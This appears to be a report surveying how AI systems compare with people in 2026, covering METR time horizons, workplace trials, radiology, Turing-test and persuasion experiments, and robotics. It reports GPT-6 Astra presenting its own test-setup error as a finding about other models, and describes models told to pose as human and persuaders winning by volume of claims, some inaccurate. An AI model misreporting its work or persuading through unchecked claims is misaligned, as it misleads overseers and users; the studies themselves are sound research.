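| 13.5 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 6.75 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 hours | 9 to 1 | 90% |

An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the task has to be a quarter as long, which makes the 80% horizon 6.75 hours.

Other reasonable assumptions give a somewhat longer horizon. For an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). At the same ratio, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would give an 80% horizon of about 10 hours. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a different curve, in which an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute the task would take a person. The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, or nearly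 nine hours here.

Tasks have to be much shorter for a model to complete them with higher reliability. A model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to 16 minutes under the illustrative slope, or just under an hour under Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

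A 27-hour horizon describes how difficult the task is, not how long the model works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It also doesn't imply a 50% chance of success on every 27-hour task. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours, and on tasks near that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

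People also fail at long tasks, so a model with a 50% success rate is not necessarily half as good as a person. METR leaves out people's failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. A direct comparison would need the human success rate within the same time.

### METR's findings in November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. This claim of human-level performance specifies both the tasks and the group of people, and it is stronger evidence than the time horizon alone.

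The results were worse where the work required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably partly because developers train models by having them practise on problems that can be scored automatically. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on the tasks that are hard to score.

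The second half of their title, "and are getting harder to measure", describes a problem METR had already run into. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged its task set to 228, including 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. By May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

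Building a benchmark with enough long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

Reanalyses by outsiders suggest that the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%. The horizons were less stable. Including people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because the tasks turned out to be harder than METR had assumed. If the human times were all too short or all too long by as much as individuals typically differ from each other, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, which would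 put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with task length. A model's time horizon could therefore grow from three minutes to 30 with little real improvement, while the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours took much more. This matters more for interpreting the past trend than for current models, whose horizons are far beyond 30 minutes.

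The larger uncertainty is whether the horizon applies to other work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and the method fails on the Remote Labor Index because long projects there are no harder for AI than short ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the benchmark trend with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. He found that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because he converted the METR figures from another index instead of using METR's own measurements of those models, but the conversion is unlikely to explain such large differences by itself.

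### From passing a test to usable work

METR has also investigated one reason why benchmark results differ from results in practice. When it measures time horizons, METR counts a program as a success if it passes automatic tests, but a company or an open-source project has to use and maintain the code afterwards. In an earlier study, METR found that success rates dropped substantially when people judged the agents' work as a whole.

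In 2026 METR asked software maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests in the SWE-bench benchmark. About half were not good enough to accept, mostly because the code was poor quality or broke the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

As a human baseline, METR also had the maintainers review human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and they turned down about a third of them. METR's estimate of one half adjusts for this strictness. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise. The study therefore shows that automatic tests overstated how much of that code was ready to use. It doesn't show that today's models would fail as often, or that the older ones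 couldn't have fixed the problems when told about them.

Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, tried AI on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for an employee. They stress that this is a failing mark, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

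The institute removed one task from the test because it had become too easy. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of six models, including the two newest, in which none met the standard for an employee. The test covers a small sample of work from one organisation, which judged the results itself. Its advantage over GDPval is that the models had to find the relevant context themselves, as an employee does.

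### Radiology: tasks and jobs

A job combines many tasks with responsibility for the result. AI can match people at a job's most prominent task without being able to do the whole job, and radiology is the best-documented case.

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists together to interpret most medical images within a few years, which would make radiologists much more efficient.

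His forecast was roughly right for some narrow tasks. In a 2023 study in the journal Radiology, Yan Chen and colleagues compared a commercial AI system with 552 people who read breast X-rays for Britain's screening programme. At a comparable setting, the system detected 91% of cancers and correctly cleared 77% of the other cases, while the average reader detected 90% and cleared 76%. This human baseline is unusually large and relevant, although only 315 of the readers were radiologists and most of the others were specially trained radiographers.

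General-purpose models were much further behind on unusual cases. *Radiology's Last Exam* (2025), by Suvrankar Datta and colleagues, tested radiologists and AI models on 50 difficult images of many kinds. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. That was more than a year ago, and models have since improved so much on other tests that GPT-5's score may no longer reflect what the best ones can do.

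The strongest evidence from practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI and radiologists working together on breast screening. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual screening, in which two radiologists read every X-ray, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a system rated the risk, then one radiologist read most of the X-rays and two read those with the highest risk. The researchers counted cancers that appeared between one screening and the next, many of which a better reading might have caught. In the final results, published in the Lancet in January 2026, there were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's criterion for being no worse. An earlier analysis had found that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

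Demand for radiologists in the United States grew despite a saving of that size. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in September 2025 that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology that year, 4% more than in 2024. Average pay was $520,000, about 48% higher than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, which uses hundreds of AI models, employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than when Hinton made his forecast, according to the New York Times.

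Reading images takes up less of a radiologist's job than outsiders assume. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time on it. They also perform procedures, talk to patients and other doctors, choose which scan to do and supervise trainees. If AI took over all the reading and nothing else changed, 64 radiologists could do the work of 100, and employment would fall unless the number of patients grew by more than 56%. AI has taken over much less than that, because a doctor usually still has to check and sign the report. Hospitals also do more scans every year.

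None of this guarantees that radiologists' jobs are safe. The figures stop in 2025, and AI could learn more of the tasks or be allowed to work without a doctor. Hinton wrongly inferred the future of a job from one task, and people could make the same mistake with a high GDPval score, because GDPval's 220 graded tasks represent only 208 of the 1,470 tasks (about 14%) that a US government database lists for the occupations it covers. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring whether AI can replace someone, at least for freelancers, because their clients often pay only for a finished project.

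## Can AI converse and argue as well as a person?

Tests of professional work such as GDPval leave out most tasks that involve talking to other people. Researchers have studied conversation separately, testing whether people can tell an AI from a person and how well an AI changes people's minds.

### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a three-player game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In what people now call the Turing test, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

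Turing proposed the game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Typed messages hide the players' voices and bodies but let the interrogator raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The imaginary witness takes about 30 seconds to add the numbers and gets the answer wrong by 100. The mistake was probably deliberate, because Turing then says that slow, inaccurate arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine.

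Turing accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose the imitation game for that reason, so a loss would prove little. But he argued that this objection would not matter if a machine could play well.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. This was a separate forecast, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues point out in *Who are you?* (2026), but later writers often treat it as the pass mark. The usual pass mark today is stricter. Interrogators should do no better than guessing, taking the machine for the human about half the time.

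### Can people tell the difference?

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports an experiment with 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI side by side for up to five minutes and then decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games and first released their results in 2025.

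The study tested the language models GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and Llama 3.1 405B from Meta, along with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. The basic instructions told a model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. A longer version added the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

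The table shows how often interrogators took each AI for the human.

| AI | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 passed easily, since interrogators chose it over the real person almost three times out of four. The evidence for Llama is weaker. It won 49 of 108 games among the undergraduates, which is not significantly below half. But its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 55%, so this result doesn't establish that it was as convincing as a person.

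ELIZA's low score shows that interrogators could usually spot a weak program. But the Prolific interrogators spotted ELIZA in only 73% of games, close to the 70% Turing had predicted for about the year 2000. Since ELIZA dates from the 1960s, this suggests that his forecast was modest.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants and conversations of exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games and Llama in 56% when the models were given the same persona as before, compared with 17% for ELIZA. Tripling the time did not help people identify these models, though it is not known whether an hour would.

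The models depended heavily on the persona. Bergen said in UC San Diego's article *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able to work out for themselves how to do so. Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't invalidate the pass, because every AI system needs some instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That is reasonable if the claim is about what a model can do with help, but it would be misleading to say that GPT-4.5 passes by default.

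### Imitation and gullible judges

The main objection to the Turing test is that it rewards imitation and relies on judges who are easy to fool. People have long attributed human qualities to simple programs, a tendency called the ELIZA effect. Some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

Interrogators also seldom asked the kind of question Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Ignorance was one of the best signs of a real person, so to pass as human a model has to leave much of its knowledge out of its answers.

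Jones and Bergen reply that the machine has to seem more human than an actual person in the same game. This answers part of the objection, because inattentive judges would guess, giving the machine 50%, not 73%. But judges who expect an AI to be polite and formal might systematically pick a slangy introvert as the human, and the human witnesses weren't advised to play one. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 with the same instructions.

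*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) criticised the design on other grounds. Participants switched between the roles of interrogator and witness, and they earned nothing extra for a correct answer. The paper's own experiment compared a two-minute chat with only an AI to a five-minute test in which a person and an AI answered side by side. In the longer test, the interrogator and the human witness each earned a 50-cent bonus if the interrogator was right. When the AI was told to act human, accuracy was 44% (18 of 41) in the short chat and 71% (22 of 31) in the longer test.

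The experiment shows that the set-up matters, but it changed several things at once and used Llama 3.2 1B, which is about 400 times smaller than the Llama model Jones and Bergen tested. Better-paid or expert interrogators might still catch stronger models.

The case for taking a pass seriously goes back to Turing. If people can't tell a machine's conversation from a person's, they have no grounds in that conversation for calling only the person intelligent. For decades, chatbots' failures in such tests counted as evidence that they lacked intelligence. It would be inconsistent to give no weight to a pass simply because one has now happened. However, Turing's argument assumed that interrogators would probe widely, and most of these didn't. The results therefore show that the models can pass for a stranger in a short text chat, which is impressive but much narrower than matching a person's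 intellect. (Whether such behaviour requires understanding is a separate question.)

Passing for a particular person is harder. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) describes using AI to imitate a volunteer's replies, based on that person's private messages. Five strangers often preferred the AI replies to the real ones, but seven people who knew the volunteer chose the real replies most often. Wellyanto's team built a similar system to imitate one of the researchers in live conversation. In 20 rounds, friends and colleagues picked the real researcher 13 times. In ten other rounds, the system competed with the researcher's friends to imitate the researcher, and interrogators chose the system seven times. Wellyanto and colleagues stress that both results are compatible with guessing.

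### From ordinary debaters to world champions

Hinton's test is whether a machine can always win a debate. The machine doesn't have to pass as human, so it can use everything it knows. Several teams have measured something close to this by having AI models and people argue with members of the public and recording how much the listeners changed their minds.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, describes an early experiment in which 820 people had short online debates, either with one another or with GPT-4. A journal published the paper in 2025. Each condition had 150 debates, and in some conditions the debater, human or AI, received personal information about the opponent.

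When GPT-4 had that personal information, the odds that its opponent would agree with it more strongly after the debate were 82% higher than in debates between people. Setting ties aside, this means GPT-4 would be more persuasive than a human debater about 65% of the time, with a plausible range of 56% to 72%. Without the information, the odds were 21% higher than in debates between people, a difference that was not statistically significant. Human debaters did not benefit from the information.

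Salvi's human debaters had no financial reason to try hard. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which human persuaders earned money for succeeding. It recruited 1,242 people, some of whom answered a ten-question quiz while a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards one of two answers. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers. They chose the answer Claude argued for on 67.5% of questions, compared with 59.9% when the persuader was a person.

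On questions where the persuader had to argue for the wrong answer, quiz takers followed Claude 46% of the time and human persuaders 35%. The gap was much smaller when the persuader argued for the right answer (89% and 85%). Claude's influence faded as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' influence didn't.

Neither experiment included skilled persuaders. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a research review from the end of 2024, found no evidence that language models were much more persuasive than human experts; better evidence became available in 2026.

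*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 members of the public and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without knowing which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with that of a chat with an AI about a non-political topic.

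The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved people by about 13 points on average. They were ahead of every group of human persuaders:

| Human persuaders | Number | Average effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
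| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers. All the elite debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They then had another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI, see which of their past conversations had worked and read what the AI would have said in their place. The last row compares them with AI in the same experiment. By that method the lead before coaching was 6.0 points, so coaching may have helped a little, but the debaters' own results did not improve significantly.

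In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 professional canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had collected donations for the charity for seven years. After chatting for about ten minutes, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

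Most of these effects did not last. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and people's from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### More claims, not better ones

AI's lead depended on how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it was about as persuasive as the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6, so a difference larger than two points is unlikely.

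It is fair to count speed as part of the AI's ability, because real users will get the fast version. But the tie shows that these models won by saying more. Message for message, they argued about as persuasively as some of the world's best debaters.

They added mostly factual claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study of what makes AI persuasive, did not settle how AI compares with skilled people, but it found that supplying information was the best strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore told their models to use it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

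Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. These findings and the quiz results mean that winning an argument is weak evidence of being right, for people as well as for AI.

### How close is this to "always wins"?

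By 2026, AI was better on average than expert persuaders at changing strangers' minds by text. No individual persuader did better than AI. The highest of 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same experiments.

AI was more persuasive than people on average, but more than half of the participants who began by opposing the position still did not support it after talking to AI. The share who did was 48%, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people.

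AI's average lead of 4.6 points over elite debaters is also small compared with how much people's responses probably vary. For example, if individual changes of opinion followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, someone who talked to AI would move further than someone who talked to an elite debater only about 56% of the time. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the figure would be 63%.

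The debaters argued directly with the AI only as practice during coaching. In the measured conversations, the debaters and the AI talked separately to members of the public, who didn't have to rebut anything. In a formal debate, a skilled opponent could attack the weakest of 37 claims, and a judge could penalise false ones. The experiments also covered only ten policy issues, so they don't test the breadth that makes Hinton's proposal interesting as a definition of AGI. Spoken debate might favour people, since AI couldn't deliver 300 words instantly. Friends, doctors or politicians might also do better than strangers with an audience that already trusts them.

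It would be hard to prove that a machine always wins debates. Even if it won 100 out of 100, its true success rate could still be as low as about 97%. To always win, it would also have to beat opponents who were right, so a machine that refused to defend false positions would fail the test.

Hinton was therefore right that AI was "not there yet" if the standard is a machine that never loses an argument. But at about the time he spoke, AI was already better than elite debaters at the easier task of persuading strangers by text, according to experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues had begun three weeks earlier.

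## What do AI systems still do worse than most people?

Ordinary people still do better than AI systems at things they hardly notice doing, such as putting a plug in a socket or judging whether a car will fit between two others. This is true even though AI systems now out-argue elite debaters by text and have solved mathematical problems that no one had solved before. The gaps are clearest in physical work and in working out from pictures how things move and what people are doing. Such gaps can close within months, so the comparisons below come from the second half of 2026.

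### Housework and other physical tasks

Stanford's BEHAVIOR Challenge is a contest in which software controls a two-armed robot in simulated houses. The 2026 edition had 100 household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. Entrants could train their software on 20,000 demonstrations in which people steered the robot by remote control. People took about six minutes per task on average, and the software had to finish each task within one and a half times the average time people took on it.

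*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-placed entry, which fully completed 41.2% of its trials. The winner completed 48.2%. The 2025 winner completed 12.4%, although it faced only 50 tasks and had more time for each.

The contest has no success rate for people, but human operators demonstrated every task 200 times with the same robot. Its arms are therefore good enough for the tasks, and most of the failures must come from the software. The operators may have had a better view than the robot's cameras provide, which would make the comparison a little unfair.

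Real robots are harder to control than simulated ones. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes trials in which OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra controlled eight robots without seeing any demonstrations. The model succeeded in 17 of 18 trials that involved picking up rigid objects and putting them down, but in only 9 of 23 trials in which a wheeled robot had to search for something. It failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, which almost any adult can do on the first try. It was also very slow. One trial with a humanoid robot took over an hour, and the model spent about 90% of each run working out what to do.

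The same researchers had GPT-6 Astra control a robot in a simulated flat where time kept passing while the model was thinking. The model left a fridge open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table. The sink overflowed while it kept pushing a tap handle that needed turning, and it turned off a burner 90 seconds after an egg had set, when the egg was already charred. These are a few selected examples, so they don't show how often the model fails.

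Companies are nevertheless sending robots into homes. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that a humanoid robot served bread and microwaved chicken in under eight minutes in a model flat in Wuhan, and that 100 of these robots had entered household testing. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco company that is betting humanoids can clean cluttered homes. A demonstration in a model flat is weak evidence of how a robot would perform in unfamiliar homes, and comparing robots with human cleaners would require success rates from many such homes.

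### Judging space and people from pictures

*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on 125 kinds of spatial puzzle, such as moving a sofa round the corner of a corridor, which they solved by clicking and dragging on a screen. People solved 94.1%, taking 33 seconds on average, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1%. The model trailed people by seven percentage points on puzzles about mentally rotating, folding or cutting objects, but by 43 points on puzzles that involved following moving objects or people through a series of frames.

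The gap is larger on questions about what a picture implies but doesn't show. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, asked 522 such questions about photos and video clips, such as why somebody stops running after a bus. Twenty people got 93.1% right and GPT-6 Astra got 53.6%. On questions about people's intentions and relationships, the people scored 89.1% and the model 46.1%. The human score is high partly because reviewers threw out questions on which people might disagree, keeping only 522 of 3,466. That doesn't explain why the model got almost half of the remaining questions wrong.

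AI systems still do much worse than people at spatial reasoning when they have sound as well as vision. In *SAVU-BENCH* (2026), which tests this with real-world sound and vision, people scored 85.0% and the best model without special training scored 46.7%.

Models can do well on some spatial tasks. In *SpaceAct* (2026), a test of reasoning and acting in three-dimensional scenes, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.2% of the tasks. Results also depend on the question format. Several models matched or beat people on *SAVU-BENCH*'s "visual grounding" questions, which offer two possible answers, but in *HumanSightBench* (2026), whose tasks people find easy, the best model solved only 31.7% of the "grounding" tasks even with three tries.

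### Getting it right every time

A system that usually succeeds may still be too unreliable to use unsupervised. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tests reliability with easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question comes in four slightly different versions, and a model passes the set only if it answers each version four times and gets all 16 answers right.

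GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, answered 97.8% of single questions correctly and passed 92.4% of the sets. The models differed much more on sets than on single questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on single questions and 63.0% on sets, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, scored 68.7% and 18.6%.

People answered one version of each question and got 90.8% right. They didn't take the repeated test, which requires 16 right answers to pass a set. If the versions are equally hard, people could pass at most about 91% of the sets, because they can't get all 16 answers right more often than they get one right. If their errors were independent, they would pass only about 21%. The best model is probably at least as consistent as the average person on these questions, even though the researchers chose questions that earlier models failed and most people passed.

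People are still more consistent on harder spatial tasks. Ding and colleagues made three versions of every puzzle. People solved all three versions of 84.8% of the puzzles, while GPT-6 Astra did so for 58.4%. The gap between occasional and regular success is widest for robots. One system described in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) completed 88 of the 100 BEHAVIOR tasks at least once in ten tries, but only 45.4% of all its tries succeeded.

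| Task | Date | People | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial puzzles on a screen | November 2026 | 94.1% | 74.1% |
| All three versions of a puzzle | November 2026 | 84.8% | 58.4% |
| What a photo or clip implies | October 2026 | 93.1% | 53.6% |
| Spatial reasoning with sound and vision | October 2026 | 85.0% | 46.7% |
| Easy questions, one try | November 2026 | 90.8% | 97.8% |

Some of these gaps may already be smaller. GPT-6 Astra was the best model in both the puzzle test and the test of implied meaning, but neither test included its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. On the picture questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 90.2% of the sets, compared with 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

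### Learning on the job

A new employee improves over weeks and keeps the skill, but most AI models stop learning when their training ends. Their connection strengths don't change while people use them, and a new session starts without the experience of earlier ones unless the system has saved it. *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay by Todd from early 2026, listed learning from more than about a week of experience among the things AI did worse than almost everyone.

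Written notes make up for part of this. In some simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra first studied demonstrations and wrote instructions, example movements and short programs for later sessions to read. On four tasks with a humanoid robot, the notes raised its success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. AI agents can also learn from practice. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), agents practised each of six BEHAVIOR tasks for 128 episodes and saved what they had learned. They then scored 46.5%, with credit for partly finished tasks, while the winner of the 2025 contest had scored 8.2% on the same six.

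AI can learn a skill and keep it, but the skill is often narrow. GPT-6 Astra did worst on a group of tasks for which it had only notes from other tasks. By contrast, a person who has opened a few fridges can usually open the next one. This difference is hard to measure because researchers rarely teach people and AI the same new job and retest both weeks later.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". This became known as Moravec's paradox.

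Kelly and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026. People were least accurate on mathematical questions (76%) and most accurate on visual ones (84%), while models got 98% of the mathematical questions and 83% of the visual ones right. Across 19 narrower categories, the ones easier for people tended to be harder for models (a correlation of −0.64). However, the researchers kept only questions that at least one model failed. This excluded tasks that are easy for both people and models, such as telling a cat from a car, so the pattern may be weaker across tasks in general.

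Moravec's explanation was that evolution has been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is so recent that people do it rather badly. This explains why seeing feels effortless, but it poorly predicts which skills machines will master. Recognising objects is a far older skill than writing, yet models had nearly caught up with trained people on ImageNet by 2020, about the same time that computers could first write a decent page.

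Another common explanation is a shortage of training data. The internet has plenty of text but few recordings of the commands that make a robot's arm fold a towel. The BEHAVIOR demonstrations total 1,950 hours, about one year of full-time work. More examples help. When Ding and colleagues trained a small model on 55,000 worked solutions to their kinds of puzzle, its success rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%.

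But data can't be the whole explanation. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) improved their winning 2025 entry from 0.26 to 0.37 (out of 1) on the original 50 tasks, mostly by training it for longer, with no new demonstrations of those tasks. On 14 tasks, they also let GPT-6 Astra control the robot after a practice session. It scored 0.64, while their own model, trained on the demonstrations, scored 0.11. They had picked tasks on which GPT-6 Astra did better in trials, so its usual advantage must be smaller. Even so, general knowledge and the ability to notice a mistake can evidently replace a lot of demonstration data.

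AI systems have to relearn a job because they lack lasting memory. When they misjudge a single photo, though, everything they need is in view, so the problem seems to be that they see badly. Ding and colleagues traced most of the strongest models' failures to misreading the screen. Extra reasoning does little to help. When Kelly and colleagues turned down Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its pass rate fell by 42 points on the mathematical sets but only 3 points on the visual ones.

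In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason. People keep looking back at a picture as they think, for example when tracing a rope through a tangle, whereas a model typically converts the picture into numbers once and works from those. In July, three people averaged 96.1% on tasks that require repeated looking, and the best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%. When models could write their own programs to analyse the pictures, the best result was 50.6%. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores no longer fairly measure the gap.

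### Does general intelligence need a body?

Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun both think such weaknesses show that language models are missing something. On the London panel, Li said she had built ImageNet because young animals are "inundated with data" and machines had too little of it, according to The Singju Post. She now makes a similar argument about spatial intelligence, which connects what people see with what they do. In an essay published the same month, she described it as the foundation for the rest of human thinking.

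LeCun often compares AI with animals and children. A cat can plan a jump without knowing any words. He argues that text alone isn't enough, because a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as there is in the text used to train a large language model. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second to the brain, which adds up to about 10^14 bytes.

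The calculation shows how much children see, but it exaggerates how much they learn from it, because one second of vision is usually almost identical to the next. People blind from birth receive practically none of those bytes and still grow up generally intelligent. Someone who has never been able to move their arms would fail every BEHAVIOR task if they had to do it by hand, and nobody would call them less than generally intelligent for that. These cases are a strong reply to anyone who treats physical skill as a requirement for general intelligence. (Definitions of AGI differ on whether it counts.)

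The reply doesn't account for the other failures. A paralysed person can tell a helper to close the fridge and turn off the burner, but GPT-6 Astra had a working robot and failed to do either in time. Blind people learn about space through touch, sound and movement, and can often find their way around a home better than current robots. Li and LeCun are therefore right that something is missing, but they may be wrong that supplying it takes a new kind of model. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, and it already beats many specialised ones at controlling robots.

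### How quickly the lists expire

Websites keep out automated programs with CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles designed so that people can solve them and computers can't. Ding and colleagues report that AI agents now solve the conventional kinds, such as distorted text and picture grids, with high success rates. Designers are therefore turning to spatial puzzles.

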